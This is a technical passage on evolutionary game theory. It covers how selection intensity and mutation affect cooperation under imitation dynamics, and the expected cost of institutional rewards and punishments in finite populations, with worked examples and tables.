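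In a two-player game with two strategies, the strategy that is more common at one intensity of selection is more common at every intensity, under any imitation rule of the kind studied. The running example is such a game, so weak selection correctly predicts which strategy does better, but gives little indication of by how much. With two strategies and groups of three or more, the Fermi rule still preserves the ranking, but a different S-shaped curve that looks almost the same can reverse it. The ranking cannot reverse in the public goods game with a constant gap, because the same strategy has the advantage at every composition.

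With three strategies, changes are common. Wu and colleagues consider a public goods game in groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1, played in a population of 100. The population can contain cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on a defector. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors are the most common at moderate intensities. Extrapolating from weak selection would therefore lead to the conclusion that punishment by fellow players solves the dilemma in this model, which is wrong for most of the range of intensities.

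To find out how often this happens, Wu and colleagues generated games with random payoffs. The ranking changed at least once in over a quarter of games with three strategies, more than half of those with four and almost all of those with eight. Social dilemmas are not a random selection of games, so the proportion among models of cooperation could be quite different. Even checking both limits can miss a change in ranking. Wu and colleagues prove that in some games with three strategies, all are equally common at β = 0 and again as β grows without bound, but the ranking changes at an intensity in between.

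Wu and colleagues use risk dominance to explain the changes. Under strong selection, the population moves towards the risk-dominant strategy in each pair, so the ranking depends on which strategy wins each pairing. Under weak selection, a strategy's rank depends on the sum of its advantages and disadvantages against all the others. A strategy with one large advantage and several small disadvantages can therefore rank high at low β and drop as β increases.

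The ranking can change at a very low intensity of selection. Wang and Durrett (2018), in a follow-up paper also called *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, study large populations in which β equals a constant divided by N. In one example, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the third strategy is the most common when the constant is small, but the second overtakes it when the constant reaches about 2. In a population of 101, that would be β = 0.02. At that intensity, a player copies the better strategy only 52% of the time, even when the payoff difference is 4, the largest in the game.

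## What does mutation change in the long run?

Without mutation, a finite population ends in full cooperation or full defection and then never changes, even if the institution still offers an incentive. Which it reaches depends on chance and on how many cooperators it starts with.

Mutation prevents a population from staying all cooperators or all defectors forever. Suppose that a player due to update switches to the other strategy with probability µ and otherwise follows the Fermi rule. Someone will then eventually switch even when every player uses the same strategy. The stationary distribution gives the share of time the population spends at each composition in the long run, and it is the same whatever the starting point.

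To calculate it, start from the single steps. With i cooperators among N players, the probabilities that their number rises or falls by one are

T⁺(i) = ((N − i)/N)·[µ + (1 − µ)(i/N)/(1 + exp(−βg))],

T⁻(i) = (i/N)·[µ + (1 − µ)((N − i)/N)/(1 + exp(βg))].

In the first formula, a defector is due to update and either mutates or copies a cooperator. In the second, a cooperator mutates or copies a defector. The number of cooperators changes by at most one at a time, so it cannot rise from i − 1 to i twice without falling back in between. In the long run, the two moves are therefore equally frequent. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, write this as

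ψ(i − 1)·T⁺(i − 1) = ψ(i)·T⁻(i),

where ψ(i) is the share of time with i cooperators. Applying the equation repeatedly gives every ψ(i) as a multiple of ψ(0), and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 fixes the rest.

### One mutant at a time

The exact solution is a long product, which makes each parameter's influence hard to see. The result is much simpler in the small-mutation limit, where each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that as µ approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time with everybody using the same strategy. Two strategies coexist for a share of time proportional to µ, and three or more for an even smaller share. Long-run behavior then depends only on how often the population moves from one uniform state to another.

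With two strategies, a population of defectors starts a successful move to cooperation with probability µφ_C per update step, where φ_C is a lone cooperator's fixation probability. A population of cooperators starts a successful move to defection with probability µφ_D. Over a long period the two moves must be equally frequent:

(time in cooperation)·µφ_D = (time in defection)·µφ_C.

The mutation rate cancels. For a constant payoff gap, the fixation probabilities derived earlier give φ_C/φ_D = γ^(N−1), with γ = exp(βg), so

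time in cooperation / time in defection = exp(β(N − 1)g).

In the running example the exponent is 50β with the incentive and −102β without it. Long-run cooperation is then:

| β | With the incentive | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.004% |
| 1 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

Although µ has no effect on the ratio, it affects how long the population stays in each state. With µ = 0.00001 and β = 0.1, the average stay is about 20,000 generations in defection and 3 million in cooperation. An institution that starts among defectors could therefore wait a very long time before the 99.3% applies to its own situation. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (Black, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) studies the mixing time, which is how long it takes until a population's state no longer depends on where it started.

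The cancellation also assumes that both kinds of mutation are equally likely. If cooperators mutate into defectors ten times as often as defectors mutate into cooperators, the ratio at β = 0.1 falls from 148 to 15, and cooperation falls from 99.3% to 93.7%. Fudenberg and Imhof give a more extreme example with three strategies and ten players. The population spends 6% of the time at one strategy when all mutations are equally likely, but 87% when players of that strategy mutate a hundred times less often than the others. With 50 players, it spends less than 1% of the time there in both cases, because selection against the strategy in that game is much more effective in the larger population.

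### How rare mutations have to be

Wu and colleagues measure the error of the small-mutation limit as half the sum of the absolute differences between the approximate and exact shares of time. The error ranges from 0, when the two distributions agree, to 1, when they do not overlap. For large populations and most two-player games with two strategies, including the donation game, they prove that the error stays small if µ is well below 1/(N ln N), which is 0.0021 for N = 101.

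Neutral drift shows where such a bound comes from. When one of the 101 players is a mutant, it takes 1,048 update steps on average until only one strategy remains, and in a uniform population a new mutant arises every 1/µ steps. If µ is very small, the population is therefore mixed for a share of about 1,048µ of the time. Keeping that share below 5% requires µ to be below about 0.00005, or one mutation in 200 generations.

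The condition is far stricter in games such as the snowdrift game, where selection preserves a mixture of the two strategies. Wu and colleagues show that µ must be below a threshold of order exp(−N)/√N, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵ for 101 players. But if selection is so weak that Nβ is around 1, the milder condition is enough for these games too.

Researchers nevertheless use the limit widely. Duong and Han rely on it for their formulas and cite work that found it useful well beyond very small mutation rates. How high the mutation rate can go before the limit becomes unreliable depends on the model. *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* models 50 players who help others according to their reputations. It reports that cooperation changes clearly once µ exceeds 0.002, and that even the social norm that best supports cooperation changes. García and Traulsen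 (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, concede that such limits often have no direct relevance to the real world, but defend them as a guide to what happens at other parameter values.

### What remains when the noise vanishes

Economists developed a related idea, stochastic stability. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not fall towards zero as the noise does. Foster and Young (1990) introduced the concept to evolutionary game theory and showed that it differs from two older notions of stability, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare mutant can invade, and the attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. A system can have several attractors, and persistent small disturbances will eventually move it from one to another.

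In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, applied this reasoning to players who nearly always choose the best reply to what others do and only rarely make a mistake. In a game with ten players, for example, strategy A might be the better reply once about 30% of them use it. If everybody uses B, about three mistakes close together are then enough to make the others switch to A, while the reverse switch requires about seven. If each mistake has probability ε, the probabilities of the two switches are of the order of ε³ and ε⁷, so with ε = 0.01 the first is roughly a hundred million times as likely. As ε approaches zero, the share of time the population spends at A, the risk-dominant strategy, approaches 100%.

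Fudenberg and Imhof point out that in these models it does not matter if some mistakes are ten times as likely as others, because a constant factor cannot make up for a difference in powers of ε. These relative likelihoods do matter under Fudenberg and Imhof's own assumptions, because one mutation can be enough to leave any uniform state.

In the running example, the incentive makes cooperation the better reply whatever the others do, so full cooperation is the only stochastically stable state under best replies, even with an incentive of 1.03. In the small-mutation limit at β = 0.1, the population still spends 0.7% of its time in defection, because imitation remains noisy even when mutation is negligible. That share disappears only if β or N grows without bound. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) gives general conditions under which a single equilibrium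 remains as mutations become rare and the population becomes large.

Stochastic stability is useful for predicting which of several conventions will prevail. But because it is defined in the limit where the mutation rate goes to zero, an institution cannot use it to estimate how many defectors to expect at the actual mutation rate.

### Defectors in a large population

The opposite simplification keeps the mutation rate fixed and lets the population grow until chance averages out. Let y be the share of defectors. Mutation turns cooperators into defectors at rate µ(1 − y) and defectors into cooperators at rate µy, a net gain of µ(1 − 2y) for defection. Imitation brings a defector due to update together with a cooperator at rate (1 − µ)y(1 − y), and a cooperator due to update together with a defector equally often. The defector is more likely to switch than the cooperator, by

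1/(1 + exp(−βg)) − 1/(1 + exp(βg)) = tanh(βg/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as βg increases. With time measured in generations, the share of defectors changes at the rate

dy/dt = µ(1 − 2y) − (1 − µ)y(1 − y)·tanh(βg/2).

It comes to rest where mutation adds as many defectors as imitation removes:

µ(1 − 2y) = (1 − µ)y(1 − y)·tanh(βg/2).

This is a replicator–mutator equation for the Fermi rule. In *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) derive the corresponding equation for the Moran process, also by letting the population grow without bound.

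With µ = 0.01 in the running example, the resting shares of defectors are:

| β | With the incentive | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 84% |

Mutation helps cooperation when there is no incentive. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) describes mutation as turning a game that defection always wins into one where both strategies coexist, at an equilibrium that moves towards 50% as mutation becomes more frequent. When the incentive is in force, the same pull towards an even split works against cooperation.

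When the share of defectors, y, is small, it is roughly µ/tanh(βg/2). Stronger selection or a larger incentive therefore lowers it, but only to about µ. At β = 1, raising the incentive from 1.52 to 3.02 cuts the share from 4.0% to 1.3%, and raising it again to 6.02 cuts it to 1.0%. Even an unlimited incentive, which brings tanh to its maximum of 1, would leave the share at 0.9999%, just below µ.

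An incentive can lead players to give up defection, but it cannot stop mutation from introducing new defectors. With µ = 0.01, the 101 players produce about one new defector per generation. However strong the incentive, a defector can switch only when it updates, which happens once a generation on average. About one defector is therefore present at any time, at a cost calculated below.

### Why the two approximations disagree

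For µ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the small-mutation limit predicts 99.3% cooperation, while the large-population equation predicts about 74%. The exact stationary distribution, calculated from the balance equation above, shows which prediction is closer. The last column gives the share of time that all 101 players cooperate.

| µ | Small-mutation limit | Large-population equation | Exact average | All cooperating |
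|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 99.3% | 96% | 94% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 74% | 71% | 0.3% |

The small-mutation limit fails in the last row because Nµ is 1.01, so about one mutant arises per generation. At β = 0.1, selection is so weak that a mutant's strategy often takes several generations to disappear. New defectors appear before the old ones have gone, so the population is almost never uniform. The limit includes defectors only on the rare occasions when they take over completely, so it leaves out those present the rest of the time.

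The large-population equation, by contrast, includes the steady supply of defectors but leaves out chance, which matters a good deal in a population of 101 at this intensity of selection. In the exact calculation, the number of defectors averages 29, with a standard deviation of 18. Since each approximation omits something that reduces cooperation, the exact average level of cooperation is below both approximations in every row.

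At β = 1 and µ = 0.01, selection removes defectors faster, and the exact average is 96% cooperation, as the large-population equation predicts. The small-mutation limit gives practically 100%, which implies almost no cost for an institution that pays for each defector it punishes. In fact, 4% of players defect on average, so the institution keeps paying. Even at this selection intensity, all 101 players cooperate only about 8% of the time.

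### Frequent mutation and more than two strategies

A mutation rate of 1% is high for genes but may be low for people, who experiment, guess and act on emotion. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) therefore call mutation "exploration" and consider rates above 10%. In their model, an exploring player picks a strategy at random from all those available, including the current one. So with two strategies, an exploration rate of 10% corresponds to µ = 0.05 in the notation used here, and neither strategy's average share can fall below 5%.

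In simulations of the five-player public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1, a population of 100 and strong selection, defectors were the majority at every exploration rate when the only other type was cooperators. When the population also included punishers, who contribute and pay to fine defectors, defectors still dominated at low exploration rates, but cooperators who did not punish became the most common type at high rates. The corresponding large-population equation has two resting points at an exploration rate of around 0.2, one near full cooperation and one near full defection. At 0.5 it has only one, which is closest to full cooperation.

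Frequent mutation keeps punishers in the population, so defectors always risk being fined. It also keeps defectors in the population, and punishers bear the cost of fining them, so cooperators who don't punish do best. If an institution outside the population imposes the fines, it bears that cost instead, so punishment no longer puts some cooperators at a disadvantage to others.

With three or more strategies, the mutation rate can change which strategy is most common, as well as the size of its lead. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2008) gives the conditions for a strategy to be more common than average under weak selection in large populations. One condition applies at low mutation rates, another at high rates, and a weighted sum of the two at any rate in between. In the running example, µ doesn't affect which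 strategy is more common, because there are only two strategies and the payoff gap between them is constant.

### Incentives in the replicator–mutator equation

*Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (Balabanova, Duong and Han, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of incentives and mutation in an infinite population. It distinguishes two kinds of mutation. Additive mutation is the spontaneous switching considered so far, which occurs at rate µ. Multiplicative mutation is an error in copying. A strategy spreads in proportion to its payoff, but a fraction q of the copies turn into the other strategy.

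Without an incentive but with both kinds of mutation, there is exactly one resting point. It is stable, has fewer than 50% cooperators, and rises with both µ and q. Copying errors alone rescue some cooperation only if they are frequent enough, namely if

q > (n − r)/((n − 2)r + n).

In the five-player example with r = 3, the threshold is q = 1/7. Below it, the population still ends in full defection. At q = 0.2, which is above the threshold, the population settles at 29% cooperators.

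The institution in this model has a fixed budget per group, as in Chen and colleagues' study of carrots and sticks. It spends part of the budget on rewards, split equally among the group's cooperators, and the rest on punishments, split equally among the defectors. Balabanova and colleagues prove that this model has at most four resting points, however large the groups. In their random samples of parameters, one or two resting points were by far the most common. If there are several, the long-run level of cooperation depends on where the population starts, which cannot happen in the running example.

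If the budget is large enough, one of the stable resting points has more than 50% cooperators. Cooperation at that point rises with the budget and falls with both kinds of mutation. It is highest under pure punishment, lower under a mixture of punishment and rewards, and lowest under pure rewards.

Punishment has this advantage because the budget is fixed. In the five-player example with µ = 0.01, no copying errors and a budget of 0.5 per group member (2.5 per group), the equation gives 6.8% defectors under rewards and 0.5% under punishments. When nearly everybody cooperates, the reward budget is divided among four or five people, while a lone defector bears the whole punishment budget. If the institution instead changes each person's payoff by the same θ, rewards and punishments lead to the same level of cooperation. Ranking punishment above rewards also considers only the level of cooperation.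 Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019) compare how well groups do overall and favour rewards when errors are common.

The 0.5% is lower than µ, which would hardly be possible under the Fermi rule, because each person can reconsider only about once a generation. In the replicator–mutator equation, the rate at which people switch grows without limit as the payoff difference grows, so a large enough punishment can bring the share of defectors as close to zero as desired. An institution that relied on this equation could therefore overestimate the effect of very large punishments.

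Some of the results for low initial cooperation need similar caution. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that, when there are two or four resting points, cooperation dies out if it starts below the lowest one. In their equation, the number of miscopied defectors is proportional to the defectors' payoff, which punishment can make negative. The share of cooperators can then fall below zero in a population that has none. Spontaneous switching and copying errors can only add cooperators to such a population, so the predicted collapse results from the form of the equation and doesn't show that mutation could destroy cooperation.

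## How is the expected cost calculated in a finite population?

An institution's spending depends on how long the population stays at each composition while it still contains both strategies. Han and Tran-Thanh found a way to calculate this for a finite population, and Duong and Han turned it into exact formulas for games with a constant payoff gap.

Both papers use the small-mutation limit, so each mutant starts a separate episode, which ends when everybody uses the same strategy again. The institution pays at every step, and the expected cost is the average total it pays per episode.

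### Counting visits

Let U be the table of probabilities of moving from one mixed composition to another in a single update step. It has N − 1 rows and N − 1 columns, one for each number of cooperators from 1 to N − 1. Multiplying U by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, U³ gives them for three, and so on. Adding all of these together, starting with the identity matrix I for zero steps, gives the expected number of steps the population spends at each composition:

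I + U + U² + U³ + … = (I − U)⁻¹.

This is the matrix version of 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a). The sum, called the fundamental matrix, is finite because chance eventually makes the population uniform. Its entry n_ij is the expected number of steps with j cooperators in an episode that starts with i.

Han and Tran-Thanh assume that the mutant is equally likely to be a cooperator among defectors or a defector among cooperators. The expected cost is then

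E = ½ Σ (n_1j + n_(N−1),j) · (bill with j cooperators),

where j runs from 1 to N − 1 and the bill is jθ for rewards or (N − j)θ for punishments.

The sum leaves out the two uniform states, so the institution pays nothing while everybody cooperates or everybody defects. This makes sense if the institution can suspend the incentive when the population becomes uniform and restore it as soon as a mutant appears. Otherwise, the sum can greatly understate the cost. Rewarding all 101 cooperators in the running example costs 153.52 per step, and with µ = 0.00001 the next mutant takes 100,000 steps to appear on average. The institution would pay about 15 million during the wait, far more than during the episode that follows. E is also a cost per episode, so converting it to a maintenance cost per generation requires knowing how often episodes occur.

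For a constant payoff gap, Duong and Han invert the matrix exactly. With γ = exp(βg), an episode that starts with a lone cooperator includes on average

N²/(j(N − j)) · (1 + γ)(γ^(N−1) − γ^(j−1))/(γ^N − 1)

steps with j cooperators. The first factor is the average length of a stay at that composition. In the running example, a stay lasts 102 steps with one cooperator but only four with 50, because a cooperator and a defector rarely compare payoffs when one of them is scarce. The remaining factor is the expected number of stays. If the episode starts with a lone defector, γ^j − 1 replaces γ^(N−1) − γ^(j−1).

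Multiplying these visits by the bills gives the following costs for the running example, with θ = 1.52:

| β | Rewards, lone cooperator | Rewards, lone defector | Rewards, average | Punishments, lone cooperator | Punishments, lone defector | Punishments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,700 | 130,200 | 80,400 | 130,200 | 30,700 | 80,400 |
| 0.1 | 66,000 | 95,600 | 80,800 | 149,400 | 7,900 | 78,700 |
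| 1 | 106,000 | 38,300 | 72,100 | 128,800 | 640 | 64,700 |
| Without bound | 80,400 | 15,500 | 48,000 | 80,400 | 155 | 40,300 |

The averages, which correspond to Duong and Han's E, change fairly little with β, although the costs being averaged change a great deal. At β = 1, for example, punishing costs 200 times as much in an episode that starts with a lone cooperator as in one that starts with a lone defector.

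Each episode that starts with a lone cooperator is one attempt at a transition to cooperation. At β = 0.1, cooperation takes over in 4.9% of these episodes, so an institution that starts among defectors needs about 20 attempts on average. It would spend about 1.3 million on rewards by the time cooperation first takes over, compared with 269,000 at β = 1 and 80,400 in the strong selection limit. Noisy imitation can therefore make the transition much more expensive, even before the institution pays to maintain cooperation.

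### The smallest sufficient incentive

Suppose the institution wants the population to cooperate for at least a share ω of the time in the long run. In the small-mutation limit, the ratio of time in cooperation to time in defection is exp(β(N − 1)g), as derived earlier. This ratio has to be at least ω/(1 − ω). Taking logarithms and replacing g with θ + δ gives

θ ≥ θ₀ = ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β) − δ.

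The second term, −δ, cancels the defectors' payoff advantage, which is enough for 50% cooperation. The first term is the extra incentive that a higher target requires, or the saving that a lower one allows. In the running example, θ₀ has these values:

| β | Target 30% | Target 70% | Target 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.87 | 5.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
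| 10 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

For targets above 50%, the required incentive falls as selection becomes stronger, because a smaller payoff advantage is enough to persuade players who respond more to payoffs. For targets below 50%, it rises. The text of Duong and Han's paper reverses these two directions, and later papers repeat the error, but the formula and Duong and Han's worked examples are correct. In those examples, the minimum incentive for 70% cooperation among three players falls from 2.32 at β = 1 to 1.94 at β = 10. Han and Tran-Thanh also conclude that weaker selection requires a larger incentive when the target is at least 50%.

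The formula also shows how much weak selection adds to the cost. At θ₀, the product βg depends only on the target and the population size. The average number of visits to each composition is therefore the same for every β, and the cost per episode is proportional to θ₀. For a target of 99%, rewards in the running example cost about 54,500 at β = 10, 56,700 at β = 1, 78,700 at β = 0.1 and 298,600 at β = 0.01.

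However, θ₀ is sufficient only if mutation is rare enough. An incentive of 1.52 exceeds the 1.48 required for 99% cooperation at β = 0.1, but with µ = 0.01 the exact calculation in the previous section gave only 71%.

### The cost under very weak and very strong selection

Write H for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1), which is 5.19 for N = 101. As β approaches zero, Duong and Han show that the expected cost approaches

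N²θH

for rewards and punishments alike. The formula is easy to check. Under neutral drift, an episode that starts with a lone cooperator includes 2N/j steps with j cooperators. Rewarding them costs jθ per step, so every composition adds the same 2Nθ to the cost, and the N − 1 compositions together add 2N(N − 1)θ. An episode that starts with a lone defector is the mirror image and costs 2Nθ(NH − N + 1) in rewards. The average of the two is N²θH.

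As β grows without bound and the incentive exceeds the payoff gap, the cost approaches

- N²θ(H + 1)/2 for rewards,
- N²θ(H + 1/(N − 1))/2 for punishments.

These are 60% and 50% of the cost under neutral drift in the running example. A lone cooperator now takes over without setbacks, and the institution pays N²θH in the process. A lone defector disappears after about one generation, which costs N²θ in rewards or N²θ/(N − 1) in punishments. Averaging the two starts therefore gives roughly half of N²θH. For large populations, H grows like the logarithm of N, and the deterministic cost of approaching 100% cooperation also grows logarithmically.

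Duong and Han also prove that, at any intensity of selection, E lies between N²θ(H + 1/(N − 1))/2 and N(N − 1)θ(H + 1). In the running example, these bounds are 40,300 and 95,000, so for a given incentive, the intensity of selection can change the average cost by at most a factor of 2.4. The intensity of selection affects the institution's budget mainly by changing how large the incentive must be.

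Whether rewards or punishments cost less depends on the sign of g. If the incentive is smaller than the payoff gap, defectors still earn more than cooperators, so cooperators are few most of the time and rewards are cheaper. If the incentive is larger, punishments are cheaper. This result depends on the assumption that episodes are equally likely to start from either uniform state.

### Why a larger incentive can cost less

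The two limits differ by a factor of about two. If the incentive exactly equals the payoff gap, g is zero and players have no reason to prefer either strategy, so the population drifts at any β and the cost is N²θH. Under strong selection, a slightly larger incentive ends the drift and nearly halves the cost. An institution that pays the smallest sufficient incentive, θ₀, may therefore be paying close to the most wasteful amount, because θ₀ is only slightly above the payoff gap when β is large.

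Duong and Han illustrate this with N = 3, b = 1.8 and c = 1, which give a payoff gap of −1.9. The population has only two mixed compositions, with one or two cooperators, so the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

Let p = 1/(1 + exp(−βg)) be the probability that the next change adds a cooperator instead of removing one. With one or two cooperators, the number of cooperators changes with probability 2/9 per step, so each stay at a composition lasts 4.5 steps on average. From one cooperator, the population moves to two with probability p, and otherwise everybody defects. From two, it moves back to one with probability 1 − p, and otherwise everybody cooperates. The population returns to its starting composition with probability p(1 − p) after each stay there, so the average number of stays, counting the first, is 1/(1 − p(1 − p)).

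If the episode starts with one cooperator, the population spends 4.5/(1 − p(1 − p)) steps with one cooperator and p times as many with two. If it starts with two, it spends the same 4.5/(1 − p(1 − p)) steps with two cooperators and 1 − p times as many with one. The institution pays θ per step in one case and 2θ in the other. Averaging the two starts gives

E = 2.25θ(4 + p)/(1 − p(1 − p)).

Suppose β is 10 and the target is 70% cooperation. The smallest sufficient incentive is 1.94, but a larger one is cheaper:

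| | θ = 1.94 | θ = 2.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a change adds a cooperator | 60% | 93% |
| Steps until the population is uniform | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| Number of individual rewards paid | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Total cost | 26.45 | 25.61 |
| Long-run cooperation | 70% | 99.5% |

With the smaller incentive, players often switch back and forth before one strategy takes over, and the institution pays for each extra step. Raising the incentive by 11% reduces the number of rewards by 13%, so the total cost falls by 3%. The larger incentive also produces far more cooperation than the institution required.

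At β = 10, the total cost rises until θ reaches 1.97, falls until 2.16 and then rises again. Any incentive between about 2.01 and 2.32 costs less in total than the minimum incentive of 1.94. Beyond 2.16, cooperators win nearly every comparison, so a larger incentive can't shorten the episode by much and mostly raises the total cost.

If players respond weakly to payoffs, the cost has no such dip. At β = 1, raising the incentive from 1.94 to 2.16 increases p only from 51% to 56%. The number of rewards stays almost the same, so the cost rises from 26.3 to 29.4.

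Duong and Han borrow the physics term "phase transition" for the change between these two patterns. The term refers to the shape of the cost curve, and the population's behaviour does not change abruptly at the critical value. A 1% larger incentive lowers the total cost if it reduces the number of payments by more than 1%. With three players, the total can fall in this way at some incentive size only if β times the size of the payoff gap exceeds 10.93. For a payoff gap of 1.9, the critical β is 10.93/1.9 = 5.75. Below it, the cost always increases with θ, so the smallest sufficient incentive is also the cheapest. Above it, the institution has to compare the cost at θ₀ with the cost at the bottom of the dip.

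The result of that comparison depends on the target. With three players and β = 10, a target of 25% requires an incentive of only 1.845, which costs 23.60, less than an incentive of 2.16 would cost. A target of 99.9999% requires 2.59, which is beyond the dip. In both cases the institution should pay the minimum required.

In larger populations, the dip appears at a lower intensity and is deeper. With 50 players and the same b and c, Duong and Han calculate a critical β of 3.04. Once β is clearly above it, the bottom of the dip is the best choice for any target between 1% and 99%, because θ₀ barely depends on the target in a population of that size. In the running example, the critical β is about 2.9. At β = 10, the minimum of 1.02 for 99% cooperation costs about 54,500 in rewards, while 1.25 costs 43,000, a saving of 21%. (Duong and Han prove that there is exactly one dip for populations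 up to a certain size, which their numerical checks put at 100 or more, and conjecture it for all sizes.)

The transition also appears when the institution mixes rewards and punishments, according to *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2022). Duong and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that the transition does not appear if the institution rewards a lone cooperator and stops once there are two.

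### Where do mutants arise?

The assumption that both kinds of episode are equally common is hard to reconcile with the target. If the population cooperates 99% of the time, and cooperators and defectors are equally likely to mutate, then about 99% of mutants are defectors appearing among cooperators. The formula for θ₀ accounts for this imbalance, but the formula for E does not.

Duong and colleagues defend the assumption that the population is equally likely to start from all cooperators or all defectors. They defend it for an intermediate timescale, long enough for one strategy to take over but too short for another mutant to appear, and point out that many simulations start this way and stop when the population becomes uniform. But an institution planning for a single episode usually knows which state it is starting from, so it needs the cost for that start rather than the average. If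 it plans for many episodes, it needs the long-run frequencies of the two starts. Duong and colleagues suggest that equal starts are reasonable when mutation is negligible and may be unsuitable when it is frequent. But rare mutation alone does not make the starts equal, because it makes episodes less frequent without changing the proportion that begin in each state.

Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, replace the assumption. (The journal version is *Cost of Institutional Incentives for Promoting Cooperation in Games* (2026).) They weight each start by the long-run share of time the population spends in the corresponding uniform state. For a constant payoff gap, with R = exp(β(N − 1)g), the cost becomes

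E = Σ [n_1j/(R + 1) + n_(N−1),j · R/(R + 1)] · (bill with j cooperators).

The limit under neutral drift is still N²θH, because both weights approach one half. Under strong selection, if cooperators have the lead, every episode starts with a single defector, and the cost approaches N²θ for rewards and N²θ/(N − 1) for punishments. In the running example, these limits are 15,500 for rewards and 155 for punishments, compared with 48,000 and 40,300 for equal starts. Punishment therefore costs one-hundredth as much as rewards, whereas with equal starts it costs 16% less.

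The difference is large under weaker selection too. At β = 0.1, the new weights give an expected cost of 95,400 for rewards and 8,900 for punishments, while equal starts gave 80,800 and 78,700. For an institution that wants to preserve cooperation long-term, equal starts overstate the cost of punishment because they count too many episodes in which nearly everybody defects.

With the new weights, raising the incentive in the three-player example from the minimum of 1.94 to 2.16 lowers the cost from 26.9 to 21.5, a saving of 20% instead of 3%. The larger incentive now also reduces the cost by making cooperation more common. More episodes then start with a lone defector, and at 2.16 these cost less in rewards than episodes that start with a lone cooperator.

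### When the payoff gap varies

Duong, Durbac and Han also extend the calculation to any two-player game with two strategies, where the payoff gap may depend on the number of cooperators. The smallest sufficient incentive depends on this gap only through its average over all mixed compositions, which replaces δ in the formula for θ₀. The cost no longer has a simple formula, so they derive its limits and otherwise calculate it numerically.

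One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with ten players. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A cooperator's average payoff is 1.33 lower than a defector's when there is one cooperator, and 2.22 lower when there are nine. The average gap is 1.78, so an incentive of 1.78 is enough for 50% cooperation.

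That incentive would be a very poor choice under strong selection. It puts cooperators ahead when there are fewer than five of them and behind when there are more, so imitation keeps moving the population back towards an even split. At β = 10, an episode would last about 770,000 steps, or 77,000 generations, and the rewards would cost nearly 7 million. An incentive of 3 keeps cooperators ahead at every composition and costs about 300 per episode. The small-mutation limit also becomes doubtful at the smaller incentive, as it does in the snowdrift game.

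Duong and colleagues' simulations of this game again show that, if selection is strong enough, the cost rises, falls sharply and rises again as the incentive grows. In the stag hunt, costs rise to a peak, drop sharply and then level off. The institution has to help cooperators while they are rare, but once they are common, their own payoffs favour them.

For the snowdrift game, which they call hawk and dove, they report that the cost of rewards increases steadily with the incentive, while the costs of punishments and mixed incentives can fall. But the cost of rewards cannot increase steadily at every intensity of selection. With their payoffs and ten players, an incentive of 2/9 keeps the population near an even split. At β = 5, rewards of that size would cost more than 850,000 per episode, while rewards of 2 would cost only about 200.

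The last game Duong and colleagues study is the collective-risk game, a common model of climate action. Each player has an endowment and can contribute a fixed fraction of it. If too few members of a group contribute, everyone in the group loses whatever they have left with a given probability. In the simulations, a contribution is a tenth of the endowment, and a group of five needs two contributors. The dip in the cost becomes more pronounced as the probability of loss rises. They attribute this to the threat of loss, which strengthens cooperation.

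Coexistence is probably another cause. If the probability of loss is 90% and the population is large, contributors earn more than non-contributors when they make up between about 3% and 65% of the population, even without an incentive. Above 65%, most groups already have enough contributors, so a further contribution is usually wasted. Imitation therefore keeps the share of contributors at around 65%, and a small reward raises that share without making everybody contribute. The institution keeps paying for as long as the mixture lasts. Only a reward large enough for contributors to earn more than non-contributors, whatever their share of the population, would end the episode quickly.

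## Why does noise raise the cost of keeping a population cooperative?

If mutation continues forever, so do the institution's payments, and their total is infinite. Duong and colleagues face this problem in their 2024 paper, which extends the cost formula to any mutation rate. With mutation, the population eventually leaves every uniform state, so the expected number of visits to each composition is infinite. Their simulations produce a finite total because they stop counting once the population becomes uniform. Under weak selection, this total falls as the mutation rate rises. Because the count ends before the next mutant appears, the fall doesn't show that mutation makes cooperation cheaper to maintain.

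The cost per generation, unlike the total, is finite. For an institution that punishes defectors, it equals the number of new defectors per generation multiplied by the average cost of each. The derivation and numbers below use Duong and Han's model and their formula for the number of visits, but they don't calculate this maintenance cost themselves.

The formulas in the previous section assume that the institution pays at every update step. For upkeep, it is easier to assume that it pays once per generation. This divides every amount by N, which is 101 in the running example.

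### What one new defector costs

Suppose everyone cooperates and one person switches to defection. The expected number of steps with k cooperators before the population is uniform again is, as before,

N²/(k(N − k)) · (1 + γ)(γ^k − 1)/(γ^N − 1), with γ = exp(βg).

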